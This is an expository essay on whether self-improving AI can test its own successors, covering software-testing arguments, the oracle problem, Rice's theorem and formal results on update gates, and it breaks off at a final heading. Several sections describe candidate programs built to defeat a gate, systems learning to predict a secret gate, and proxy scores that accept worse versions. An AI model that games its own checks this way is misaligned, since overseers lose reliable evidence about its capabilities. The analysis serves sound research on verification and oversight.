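# Can a program check that a new version of itself is better? Software validation and the limits of self-improving AI

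## The argument that software testing limits self-improving machines

Software testing means running a program to check whether it behaves as it should. Self-improving AI is software that produces new versions of itself, each meant to be more capable than the last. Writers such as Vernor Vinge and Nick Bostrom have warned that once this process is under way near the human level, it could accelerate and soon produce machines far more intelligent than humans, an event usually called the singularity. In *The Machines will Stumble*, Jason Arbon, who has founded several software-testing companies, asks how such a machine would test each new version of itself. He thinks no machine could do this well enough, and that the difficulty of testing will therefore hold machines somewhere near the human level.

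### Arbon's essay as an argument

The essay is a short, joking piece for a trade magazine, and Arbon does not number his steps. In order, they come to this:

1. A machine that improves itself must find each better version by testing, because producing new versions does not tell it which of them are better.
2. A test needs either answers known in advance or a judge at least as intelligent as the thing under test.
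3. Simulated evolution, which seems to need neither, returns only what its environment rewards.
4. Nobody knows how to validate complex software, which is "perhaps the largest unsolved problem in Computer Science".
5. Therefore machines will stall near the human level.

Arbon supports the first premise with the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that holds every possible book. It contains all of Shakespeare and Arbon's own article, but a reader has to find them among the gibberish. He then assumes that machines have nearly unlimited computing power and generate every possible program. Those programs include the better versions, but the machine still has to pick them out. He adds that size doesn't identify the better ones, since dolphins have larger brains than people but don't write code.

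Arbon supports the second premise in two ways. He first describes how machines learn now. People label thousands of videos "cat" or "dog", a program guesses, and the labels show whether the guess was right. He thinks this method is unlikely to produce anything much more intelligent than the people whose judgment supplies the answers. He also argues that "It takes intelligence to recognize intelligence", and more of it to recognize a greater one. A monkey could not tell the books in the library apart, and a reader from the second century would take a book on Newtonian mechanics for nonsense. He applies the same view to everyday work, and told TechBeacon, a trade site, that a tester has to be smarter than the programmer to find the problems in the code.

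Arbon gets one detail wrong in writing that when a neural network answers incorrectly, a few of its numbers change at random, again and again, until some version works. Training software instead calculates how a slight change in each adjustable number would affect the error. It then uses these calculations, called the gradient, to move all the numbers a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Chance comes in mainly through the starting values and the order of the examples. The mistake does little to weaken the second premise, because training still needs something to measure the error against, which in the cat-and-dog case is the human labels.

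Arbon calls simulated evolution the "one last hope" for testing a superior program without knowing the answer ahead of time. People, or the machines themselves, could build virtual worlds, set conditions for success and failure, and let programs compete and reproduce. He objects that whoever defines the world also defines the winner. A world of tall trees will fill up with giraffes, which shows only that giraffes suit tall trees. The reach of an animal's neck is a *proxy score* here, a measurable stand-in for the quality somebody really wants. Arbon also considers letting the programs loose in the real world, where no designer sets the conditions. He expects that to produce human-like intelligence again, but the only reason he gives is the conditions themselves.

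Arbon supports the fourth premise with a few anecdotes. Elon Musk, explaining delays to rocket launches, said the critical task was verifying a table of failures and responses. Tesla's cars keep receiving software patches. The Intel engineers who built Stephen Hawking's speech software joked that he enjoyed finding the bugs. These stories show that able, well-funded teams ship faults and spend a great deal of effort looking for them, but they are weak evidence for a claim about computer science as a whole. Arbon does not mention the research literature that supports the claim better.

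Arbon thinks it very unlikely that machines will ever be more intelligent than people. He also thinks that if they were, slow and costly testing would still keep them from "breakaway", the stage at which they quickly create ever more intelligent successors. The second claim is weaker, so a reader might accept it and reject the first. Arbon ends the essay with a wager: a human who reads it in 2035, and whose boss isn't a machine, may conclude that he was right.

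### What Arbon has said since

The essay is undated but was probably written before the spring of 2019. Its byline gives Arbon's company as AppDiff, and Harvard's *Putting AI bots to the test* (2019) describes the testing company Test.ai as "formerly and legally Appdiff". By that spring, Arbon was writing as chief executive of Test.ai.

By then Arbon was also predicting something close to the opposite. In *Rise of the machines*, written ahead of a testers' conference, he forecast an "AI testing singularity", when software can test itself without human intervention. He called it inevitable and added that AI can learn from data it generates itself, in a loop that produces an improvement within minutes. TechWell (2019) printed a version of this forecast in April of that year. In a later interview, DZone's *Jason Arbon*, he says that machines must "even test themselves" if they are to become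 superhuman, and imagines a $100 billion system that helps AI to do so. He suggests that such a system could bring about the singularity. He still considers testing the decisive problem, but now thinks money and talent might solve it.

His current argument is more about how much work testing takes. TestGuild's *Testing AI* (2026), a podcast episode about his new book of that name, presents him as arguing that AI is taking over the writing of code, and that the remaining job is to decide, on evidence, whether to release what a machine has produced. He calls this "confidence engineering". He also argues that the demand for testing grows with the square of the amount of code, so that ten times as much generated code needs roughly a hundred times as much testing. A square law would follow if every part of a program could interfere with every other part, since ten parts form 45 pairs and a hundred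 parts form 4,950. Real programs keep many of their parts separate, so the figure is best read as a rule of thumb. Even taken literally, it means that testing grows faster than the code, but it doesn't set a point at which improvement must stop.

Arbon also does not claim that machines already test well. In *The Awkward Truths of AI–Tester Collaboration*, he grants that AI can cover more than human teams can, but reports that it also misses obvious problems and overwhelms testers with noise.

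### Bach's regress and the bootstrap fallacy

Testers had raised the objection before Arbon. In *The Future Will Need Us to Reboot It*, James Bach (2007) remarks that people who aren't testers conceived the singularity. His main argument is a regress: a master program able to take over from humanity would need an even more masterful program to debug it, that program would need its own debugger, and so on without end. The regress assumes that a debugger must surpass whatever it debugs. Arbon's second premise is slightly weaker, since a judge of equal intelligence would satisfy it.

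Bach also predicts a "Complexity Barrier". He expects technology to break down more easily as it becomes more complex, and the energy and resources needed to get past this barrier to approach infinity. He also doubts that anyone could recognise success. People can tell a real Ferrari from a wax one because they know how a Ferrari works, but nobody understands intelligence in that way. When a commenter proposed running a human brain inside a computer, Bach answered that a tester would need, among much else, something like a specification of the human mind. He writes that he can't take the Singularity seriously until he sees "a workable test plan" for it.

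His replies to other readers are milder. He hopes for a gradual singularity in which many small reliability problems act as a "brake" while people patiently overcome or evade them. This is hard to reconcile with a barrier that takes resources approaching infinity to pass, because such a barrier would prevent the singularity rather than delay it and give people time to adjust.

Researchers in AI and cognitive science had a related doctrine that did not come from software testing. They called the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". J. Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, traces the label to decades of learning programs that started well and then stalled. He uses "universality" for the disputed level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit. Universality is more than the ability to build one's equal, because people might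 build a machine as intelligent as themselves even if neither they nor the machine could improve indefinitely.

Hall sets out the case against universality. Chimpanzees learn but will never create a chimp-level AI, and humans show no runaway self-improvement either. As of 2007, AI programs that learned from experience could not learn outside an area fixed beforehand, and the general ones "learned" only when somebody programmed them. AM and Eurisko, two programs by Douglas Lenat, came closest to the kind of learning that researchers wanted, but both stalled. The theoretical argument is that a system that learns quickly must start with an inductive bias, a preference for some explanations over others. A strong bias narrows what the system can learn and makes it more likely to settle on a solution that no small change improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere.

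Hall does not accept the doctrine he describes. Evolution also searches and builds, he points out, and if search alone set the limit it should have run out of steam with single-celled life. He finds his most compelling case in the scientific community. Each scientist has a limited memory and a limited life, and can become set in a mistaken view, but there appears to be no upper bound on what science as a whole can learn. A machine of human-level intelligence would make it possible to build one that emulates the whole community. He therefore concludes that universality is possible, while expecting any takeoff to be slow, because a community of machines at the level of research scientists would have to come first. (He also expected the early human-level machines to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", which has aged badly if Arbon is right about who now writes the code.)

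The phrase "complexity barrier" also predates Bach's use of it. According to Hall, John von Neumann used it for a barrier that a machine might get past, and his search for such machines led him to study self-replication.

Believers in the bootstrap fallacy doubt that a machine can keep coming up with better ideas, while Arbon assumes the machine already has every possible idea and doubts that it can tell which ones are better. His argument could therefore hold even if machines became much better at generating programs. Whether it does depends on what a test requires.

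### Specifications, oracles and the oracle problem

A program's *specification* is a precise statement of what the program should do. Suppose a delivery firm has a route planner that takes a list of addresses each morning and prints the order in which a van should visit them. Its specification might require the output to contain every address exactly once, in an order that makes the round trip from the depot as short as possible.

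*Verification* means checking that a program meets its specification. People usually do this by running the program on a selection of inputs. The most demanding kind is *formal verification*, a machine-checked mathematical proof that the program meets its specification on every input. *Validation* means checking that the program does what is wanted, including whether the specification was the right one. A route planner specified to find the shortest route may pass verification but fail validation if that route runs through the city centre at rush hour and the firm pays its drivers by the hour. Testers often use "validation" for both, and Arbon does not separate them.

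Suppose the firm installs a new version that can handle 200 addresses instead of 50, but it leaves out a customer because two customers live in the same building. The old version handled this case correctly, so the new version's failure is called a *regression*.

To notice any of this, a tester needs a *test oracle*, a way to determine whether a program's output on a given input is right. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes the textbook picture, in which a test compares the program's result with an expected result or with the output of a reference program. The firm can easily get an expected result for five addresses, because a simple program can try all 120 possible orders. Thirty addresses allow about 2.7 × 10³² orders, and a computer that tried a trillion every second would need more than eight trillion years. Cleverer methods find the shortest route much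 faster, but they are complicated programs that also need to be checked.

The difficulty of obtaining such verdicts is called the *oracle problem*. "The Oracle Problem in Software Testing", a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, credits William Howden with first using the term "test oracle", in 1978. Howden later observed that many applications offer no simple way to validate their output automatically. Elaine Weyuker put the problem most sharply in "On Testing Non-testable Programs" (1982). Some programs are written to find answers that nobody knows, so testers have no correct answer to compare the output with. Weyuker suggested writing a second program, perhaps simpler and slower, and comparing the two outputs. An AI system meant to surpass its makers looks like an extreme case of a non-testable program, and this is the strongest reading of Arbon's second premise.

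Barr and colleagues formalise the problem by imagining a *ground truth*, G, which gives the right verdict on every behaviour of the program, and which people can know only in the most trivial cases. A real oracle, D, is a procedure that accepts some behaviours, rejects others, and may give no verdict on the rest. They call D sound if everything it accepts is right, so that D(a) implies G(a) for every behaviour a. They call it complete if it accepts everything that is right, so that G(a) implies D(a). They write that oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete, and that testers work with partly correct ones. When every automatic source of verdicts falls short, the last resort is a human who has some idea of what the program should do.

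Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that the survey counts, 317 concern oracles that someone specifies, usually in a formal language. Another 245 concern oracles derived from existing material, such as documentation or an older version of the program, and 76 concern oracles that rely on obvious faults such as crashes. Only 56, or about 8 per cent, deal with cases where no automatic oracle is available. The survey also notes that researchers had made significant advances in generating test inputs automatically, but that these advances did not show whether the resulting outputs were correct. Arbon's Library of Babel illustrates the same problem on a larger scale, with many candidates and too few ways to judge them. The problem remained when *Using Machine Learning to Generate Test Oracles* (2021) reviewed attempts to learn oracles from data.

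For a machine that replaces itself, the obvious oracle is its own previous version. Regression testing already works this way. Testers assume that the old version was right about whatever it already did, and look for differences. Barr and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change to show how far this assumption holds. In what follows, D₁ is the oracle for the old version and D₂ is the oracle for the new one. If the change only repairs a fault, the desired behaviour stays the same, so D₂ is the same as D₁. If the change adds a feature, D₂ is D₁ plus a part that covers the new behaviour, which somebody has to supply. If the requirements have changed, D₁ and D₂ disagree about at least one case, and a tester who still uses D₁ there will get the wrong verdict.

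A more intelligent version would presumably give new answers to old questions. If the old answer was poor, a tester who treats it as the expected result will mark the improvement as a fault. Comparing the new version with the old one can therefore help to show that it has lost no abilities, but testers need other evidence to show that it has improved.

### Correct, better, and better at what people want

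Testing a new version of a program such as the route planner can mean at least three things. The first is checking whether the new version is correct, meaning that it prints the shortest route for every possible list of addresses. The second is checking whether it is better than the old version. The firm might run both on the same thousand mornings, make sure that neither leaves out a customer, and compare the total kilometres, which it can do without knowing the shortest routes. The third is checking whether the new version is better at what the firm wants, which might be fewer hours on the road or fewer complaints. Total kilometres are only a rough measure of these.

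The answers to these questions can differ. A planner may beat its predecessor every day without ever finding the shortest route, and one that always finds it may still make the drivers late. Arbon's essay covers all of these questions without distinguishing between them. The patches for Tesla's cars concern correctness. When he says that machines must "verify the new programs are better than the last", he is asking for a comparison. The giraffes raise the question of whether what the virtual world measured was what people wanted, since it selected for that quite successfully. Bach's complaints are mostly about correctness and reliability, but his wax Ferrari example is about knowing what to look for.

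A self-improving machine needs a procedure, here called the *gate*, that accepts or rejects each proposed new version. The gate makes a *false acceptance* when it accepts a version that is not an improvement, and a *false rejection* when it rejects one that is. A *sound gate* never makes a false acceptance, and a *complete gate* never makes a false rejection. These definitions of sound and complete follow those of Barr and colleagues, with "improvement" in place of "right". Either error is easy to avoid by itself. For example, a gate that rejects every version is sound, but it prevents the machine from ever changing.

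A general solution to validation would be a single procedure that takes any program, any proposed successor and any purpose, and always returns the right verdict, making it both sound and complete for all software. It would also have to find out what the purpose really was, since a specification may fail to express what people want. Nobody has such a procedure, and human engineers have always worked without one. A self-improving machine would have to judge only its own successors, and it could reject some good ones and still improve. Arbon's argument therefore works only if the lack of a general method implies that this narrower check would also fail. How safe that inference is depends on why the general method is missing. Part of the reason is mathematical, since no program can decide, for every other program, even whether it will ever stop running.

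## What no automatic checker can decide

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs eventually stop and others run for ever, and it can be hard to tell which a given program will do. One short program takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Mathematicians do not know whether it stops for every starting number. Running it can only confirm that it stops for particular numbers, because a program that is still running after a year might be about to finish. The *halting problem* is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this in every case.

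The usual proof assumes that a perfect halting checker exists. A programmer could then write a second program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker predicts it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts it will loop forever. The checker is wrong about this program either way, so it is not perfect.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that extends this result to any property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it is under a hundred lines long.

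The proof shows that any such checker could be used to decide whether any given program stops. Suppose an algorithm could decide, for every program, whether it is a correct route planner. Given a program A that may or may not stop, and a planner known to be correct, we can write a new program that runs A, throws away the result, and then plans the route with the correct planner. If A stops, the new program is a correct route planner. If A never stops, the new program never prints a route. The algorithm's answer for the new program would therefore reveal whether A stops, but no algorithm can decide that for every program.

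The same construction shows that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave alike. The new program and the correct planner behave alike exactly when A stops. So although regression tests can reveal a difference between two versions, no general method can always establish that there is none.

Whether a new version of a program is better than the old one is also a question about its behaviour, so Rice's theorem rules out a general test for improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this conclusion to Wiedermann (2012) and adds that such limits constrain self-improvement without ruling it out. The theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs, so people and machines can still settle particular cases. For example, a programmer who has only renamed a variable can be quite sure that the program still does the same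 thing.

The proof also doesn't depend on how intelligent the program or the checker is. It applies to programs that a beginner could write and to any checker that follows an algorithm, however capable. It therefore gives no reason to expect improvement to stop near the human level rather than far below or above it.

### A gate that must always answer

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to a machine that replaces itself. It treats an AI agent, including its trained model and code, as a program p. The agent's true score, J(p), measures what people really want from it, and there may be no way to compute it. A proposed new version q is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). The gate, V, takes p and q as input and must always halt, returning 1 to accept q or 0 to reject it. V is sound if V(p, q) = 1 implies J(q) > J(p), and complete if J(q) > J(p)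 implies V(p, q) = 1.

Their Theorem 1 is that no gate can be both sound and complete for all pairs of programs. They prove it for a very simple score. J(p) is 1 if p halts and prints 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise J(p) is 0. Let p be a program that prints 0, so that J(p) = 0. The candidate q then works as follows on the input 0:

1. Run the gate on p and q.
2. If the gate accepts q, print 0.
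3. If the gate rejects q, print 1.

For the first step, q needs its own text. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can be written to use its own text this way. The gate always halts, so q always gets past the first step. If the gate accepts q, then q prints 0 and is no improvement, so the gate is unsound. If the gate rejects q, then q prints 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is incomplete.

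The same argument works for any score that depends only on behaviour, as long as one possible behaviour scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof adds a specific candidate that defeats the gate by using the gate's own verdict, and they see this as the formal counterpart of AI systems that exploit their tests.

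This limit may matter little for a self-improving machine. A sound gate has to reject q and so misses a real improvement. But q is then no better than a one-line program that prints 1, and the theorem does not rule out a sound gate that accepts that program instead.

A machine that can find one good candidate also does not need to judge every candidate correctly. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a search program that receives the old version and the code that generates a list of proposals. The program must always halt, and it must either return a proposal from the list or report that it found no improvement. It is sound if every proposal it returns is an improvement. It is "weakly complete" if it returns some proposal whenever the list contains an improvement.

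By Theorem 2, no search program can always return only improvements on p and also find one whenever the list contains one. The proof uses a list whose first entry is a new candidate q and whose other entries are all the old version p. The program q runs the search program on this same list. If the search returns q, then q prints 0 and is no better than p. If the search returns p or reports that there is no improvement, then q prints 1, and the search has missed the only improvement on the list.

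This is a more serious failure, because the list contains no alternative to q. The list was also designed to defeat one particular search program. If it included the one-line program that prints 1, a sound search could find it and the machine would improve.

### Random and hidden gates

Letting the gate flip coins does not get around Theorem 1 if the gate always halts, even though q could not be sure of the verdict. Moser and colleagues consider a gate that accepts each improvement with probability at least two thirds and each non-improvement with probability at most one third. If the gate halts whatever the coins show, it can use only finitely many sequences of flips on a given pair of programs. An ordinary program could try them all, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept the candidate when that probability is at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete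 gate that uses no coins, which Theorem 1 rules out.

This result concerns a gate that is fairly reliable on every possible pair of programs. A gate could still be right 99 per cent of the time on the candidates a particular machine tends to produce.

Keeping the gate secret may prevent anyone from writing q, because writing it requires the gate's code. But q is still a possible program, and the gate still fails on it. Secrecy can also become less effective, because a system that sees which of its proposals succeed can learn to predict the gate. Moser and colleagues call secrecy a defence against a specific attacker rather than a repair of the guarantee. That defence may be enough for a machine that isn't trying to defeat its gate.

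Theorem 1 also applies to a gate that keeps a memory and changes its behaviour over time. At any given moment the gate is in a definite state, and the theorem provides a candidate that defeats it in that state. The theorem still applies if the machine is divided into several agents, some proposing changes and others reviewing them, because a single program can simulate the whole group.

### What time limits restore

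These proofs all allow programs unlimited running time, but in practice testers set time limits. Let J_T(p) be 1 if p halts and prints 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. Any computer can calculate this score by running p for up to T steps. Moser and colleagues also limit the search to the first B proposals and allow a fixed number of steps to generate each one.

A sound and weakly complete search then exists (their Theorem 3). It generates each proposal in turn, skips any that takes too long to generate, runs the others for T steps, and returns the first whose time-limited score is higher than the old version's. If there is none, it reports that it found nothing. With a thousand proposals, and a million steps each for generating and running a proposal, the search takes about two billion steps, which is little work for a modern computer.

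The candidate q no longer causes trouble. Before printing anything, it would have to run the whole search itself, which takes more than T steps because the search runs candidates for up to T steps each. So q runs out of time, and its time-limited score is 0. Moser and colleagues checked their first three theorems with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

The positive result extends to agents that act in an environment, provided that everything is finite and the probabilities and rewards are exact fractions. The computation required rises steeply. If an agent can receive any of ten observations at each of 20 steps, an exhaustive check may have to cover 10²⁰ possible histories. An automatic gate for such an agent can therefore exist in principle but be far too slow to use. Without exact fractions, even deciding which of two scores is higher may be impossible, although a gate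 can still accept an update when its estimates show a large enough gap.

### Three accepted updates that lower the true score

Theorem 3 guarantees improvement only in the time-limited score, which is a proxy for the true one. Moser and colleagues show that the two can move in opposite directions at every update, even when nobody is trying to deceive the gate.

Suppose that an agent faces six tasks, numbered 0 to 5, and succeeds on a task by printing 1. The true score counts all its successes, however long they take. The measured score counts only those within the time limit. The original version, p₀, solves every task but always just misses the limit. Each new version solves one more task quickly and gives up on another altogether:

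| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | none | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | none | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 0, 1, 2 | none | 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that uses the measured score accepts all three updates, and each decision is correct by that measure, but the machine loses half its abilities. A delivery firm could make the same mistake if it tested each route planner with a ten-second limit when its drivers could easily wait a minute. It might replace a slow planner that handles every delivery list with a fast one that handles half of them.

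The gate may accept a worse version if the time limit prevents it from counting some of the old version's successes. Missing some of the new version's successes is less serious, because the gate may then reject an improvement, but the machine keeps the version it has.

The damage in this example is limited because every success within the time limit is also a true success, so the true score can never be lower than the measured one. Once both scores reach 3, any update the gate accepts must raise the measured score to at least 4, so the true score must also rise to at least 4. A proxy that counts some failures as successes does not limit the damage in this way.

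Moser and colleagues recommend a short limit for routine updates and occasionally repeating the tests with a longer one. A limit long enough to include the late answers would reveal the loss here. They leave open how quickly the true score could fall if the system proposing the updates adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

### Yampolskiy's list of obstacles

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys many possible limits on self-improvement. Yampolskiy overstates Rice's theorem, as though nobody could test an arbitrarily chosen program for a property such as being very intelligent. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but any particular program may be easy to judge. He then grants that programs designed for a specific goal avoid the problem.

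Yampolskiy thinks testing would still be difficult for self-improving systems. One version may be better at chess and the other at poker, and he writes that every change involves such a trade-off. That is too strong, since a version that gives the same answers in half the time may lose nothing. When there is a trade-off, somebody has to decide how much chess and poker matter before an automatic checker can compare the versions. This is a validation problem, and Rice's theorem is not relevant to it. Yampolskiy also says that a system would have to test intelligence above its own level, and that nobody knows how to do this. This claim is close to Arbon's second premise, and Yampolskiy does not prove it either.

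Yampolskiy's concern about accumulated errors is more persuasive. Some faults do no immediate harm, so they are hard to notice. A self-improving system might pass them on, as living things pass on mutations, until they combine to cause a breakdown or impair its ability to evaluate later versions. Whether this would happen depends on how quickly faults appear and how quickly tests find them, and Yampolskiy gives no figures for either.

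Yampolskiy also reports a result by Matt Mahoney about algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. If a program generates its own successors without outside information, the first version and the number n are enough to specify the nth version. The complexity of the successors can therefore grow only about as fast as the logarithm of n. Yampolskiy infers that such a system could gain very little knowledge. But a short program can do a great deal given enough time. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and a program only slightly longer could in principle work out the best move in every position. A real system can also learn from the outside world, which Mahoney's result does not cover.

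Finally, Yampolskiy offers a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it. He argues that the rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. The argument uses "can solve" in two senses. A child who cannot read may be able to learn to read, but this doesn't mean that she can already read. Similarly, a program may be unable to solve a problem now and still be able to turn itself into one that can.

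Yampolskiy does not claim to have settled the matter. He says physics limits all computation, but thinks present systems are probably so far from those limits that a machine approaching them would still look superintelligent to people. He expects the debate to continue until somebody finds an insurmountable obstacle or builds such a machine.

### The claim that only unchanging systems can stay certified

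In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from Rice's theorem, arguing that an algorithm can certify that a system will remain safe only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing. If he is right, a system that keeps improving itself could never have a lasting certificate.

He imagines a fixed rule that turns each version of a program into the next. He assumes that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that the next version's behaviour depends only on the present version's behaviour. He also assumes that a program which never halts on any input counts as unsafe and remains so under the rule. His Theorem 7 is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its successor has the same status, safe or unsafe. This is correct, because having the same status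 as one's successor is a property of the program's behaviour, and Rice's theorem applies to it.

His further conclusion, that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe after the next change, holds for some rules for changing the program but does not follow from his conditions. A rule that replaces every program with one that never halts meets all of them, yet anyone who knows that the present version is safe can tell that the next one won't be. The theorem's difficulty comes from not knowing whether the present version is safe, and here that is given. His conclusion does hold if, for example, safety depends only on the answer to input 0 and the new version answers input 0 as the old one answered input 1, because knowing that the old version was safe then doesn't help to determine whether the new one is.

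A system can also keep changing and still have a lasting certificate. Suppose a program is safe if it prints 1 on input 0. An update rule makes each new version answer both input 0 and input 2 as the old version answered input 2, and adds 1 to the old version's answer to input 1. If the first version prints 1 on inputs 0 and 2, and 0 on input 1, every later version is safe, although its answer to input 1 keeps growing. This rule also meets the conditions of Theorem 7, since it would turn a safe program that prints 1 on input 0 and 5 on input 2 into an unsafe one.

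Gumbau Mezquita also discusses the regress of checkers that Bach described. He argues that a supervisor weaker than the system can miss its faults, while an equally capable one needs its own supervisor. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) had made a similar point about proofs and software. Each checker may contain errors, so more checking can bring people closer to certainty but never get them all the way there.

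Gumbau Mezquita's version needs two further assumptions. He assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, although people could leave the supervisor unchanged while the system changes. He also assumes that a checker that finishes can examine a program's behaviour on only some of its inputs. This is true if the checker only runs the program, but a checker that reads the code can tell, without running it, that a one-line program prints 1 on every input.

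His result about testing is sound within these limits. If a checker tests only a finite set of inputs chosen in advance, and accepts any version that gets them right, some series of versions will pass every time and be wrong on every other input. Such versions have to be built around the chosen inputs. A tester who picked even a few inputs at random after the versions were built would probably expose them.

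Real computers are finite, and Melo and colleagues (2025) proposed to avoid undecidability by restricting AI to machines that are sure to halt. Gumbau Mezquita replies with a theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which he takes to show that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. He accepts that an exhaustive search can settle the question for any one fixed configuration, though the search may be impractically long, as it would be for chess, which has roughly 10⁴⁴ positions. But a gate has to judge only the version submitted to it, and it can keep that version switched off until the check is finished. Gumbau Mezquita allows for such pauses, though they cause delay. He also accepts that restricting the permitted changes can take a system outside Theorem 7.

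### Gates that remain possible

Moser and colleagues say that their theorems do not rule out self-improvement or useful gates for restricted settings. One such restriction is to let a machine choose only from a list of edits that are known to leave every output the same. A gate can then check that the edit is on the list and compare running times on a set of examples, without having to decide whether two arbitrary programs behave alike. But this restriction excludes every improvement that needs a different kind of edit, possibly including the most valuable ones.

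A gate can also require a person's decision. The theorems don't apply to such a gate, because they cover only gates that are algorithms from start to finish. People may still judge incorrectly, and Arbon thinks they could not judge a machine much more intelligent than themselves.

A checker could instead accept some risk of error. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a gate by how often it accepts harmful changes and how often it accepts beneficial ones. It finds that gates that only classify changes as safe or unsafe are severely limited if the risk of accepting a harmful change has to shrink quickly from one update to the next. Gates that verify each change do much better, and their usefulness can grow in proportion to the number of updates.

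A machine can also keep soundness and give up completeness. A gate that accepts only changes with a mathematical proof of improvement does this. A simpler gate could use the same six tasks and time limit. It would count every task that the old version has not finished in time as a possible success, and accept a new version only if it solved more tasks within the limit than the old version's actual and possible successes combined. That total is six for p₀, which might yet solve every task, so the gate rejects p₁. It also rejects the other two updates in the table. If the machine were already at p₁, which has certainly failed one task, the gate would accept a version that solved all six in time.

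This gate never accepts a new version that scores worse, even on the true score, which ignores time. It will reject some real improvements, though longer runs would let it accept more of them. It works because anyone can check whether a program has printed 1. For most tasks worth improving at, the gate would first need a way to check whether an answer is right.

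## Answers that are easier to check than to find

Arbon's second premise is that, without answers known in advance, only a judge at least as intelligent as a system can test it. Factoring is a counterexample. Finding the two primes whose product is 8,051 takes some work by hand, but anyone told that they are 83 and 97 can multiply them to confirm it. The difference in effort grows with the size of the numbers. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of the product of two primes with 1,000 digits each. Checking a proposed pair of factors takes a split second, while finding the pair is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on this difference.

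Sudoku works the same way. Solving a puzzle means trying many combinations of digits, but checking a completed grid only means confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit once. The AI researcher Jason Wei uses this example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, but he also gives cases where checking is no easier. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet of only bison and broccoli takes seconds to propose but years to test. Arbon's premise is therefore false for some tasks, though it may still be true for others.

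### The class NP

NP is a large class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. Every "yes" has a short *certificate*, extra output that lets a simple checker confirm the answer without recomputing it. More exactly, a problem is in NP if there is a checking algorithm V such that the answer for an input x is "yes" exactly when V(x, w) = 1 for some certificate w. The length of w and the running time of V must both be polynomial in the size of x, which means they grow no faster than some fixed power of it, such as its square or cube.

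Suppose the delivery firm asks its route planner whether any round trip through 200 addresses is shorter than 300 kilometres. If there is one, the route itself is the certificate. The checker confirms that the route includes every address and adds up the distances, which takes no skill at planning routes.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time without a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. Most researchers believe that NP contains problems that are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

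The definition of NP does not require a "no" answer to be easy to check. If every route is longer than 300 kilometres, there may be no short proof of that, and so no short proof that a given route is the shortest. But it is sometimes possible to show that a route is close to the shortest. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, mentions a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length. Mathematicians establish such a figure without knowing the shortest tour by calculating a length that no tour can beat and comparing the tour with that. The firm could judge its planner in the same way.

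### Checking a matrix product

Some answers are easy to check even without a certificate. A matrix is a grid of numbers. A computer multiplies two matrices by combining each row of one with each column of the other. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the method taught in schools takes a billion multiplications. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster way to check the result.

A small case shows how it works. Writing each matrix as a list of its rows, let A = [[1,2],[3,4]] and B = [[5,6],[7,8]]. The correct product is [[19,22],[43,50]], but a faulty program returns C = [[19,22],[43,51]]. The checker picks a random vector r, a list of numbers that are each 0 or 1. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is the true product, the two always agree. Here there are four possible vectors:

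| r | B times r | A times (B times r) | C times r | Error exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | no |
| (1,0) | (5,7) | (19,43) | (19,43) | no |
| (0,1) | (6,8) | (22,50) | (22,51) | yes |
| (1,1) | (11,15) | (41,93) | (41,94) | yes |

A random vector misses an error with a probability of at most one half, whatever the size of the matrices. To see why, suppose that C is wrong in row i and column j, and fix every entry of r except the jth. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides in row i by exactly the size of the error, so at least one of the two values makes the difference nonzero and exposes the error. The probability that twenty independent vectors all miss it is therefore at most 1 in 1,048,576. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion.

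Arbon remarks that one misplaced word can change the plot and meaning of a whole play. Freivalds' method catches an error just as small, one wrong entry in a million, without recalculating any entry of the product. But the checker must pick the vectors after it receives C. If the program's author knew that the only vector would be (1,0), the product could pass with its whole second column wrong.

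### Programs that help to check their own answers

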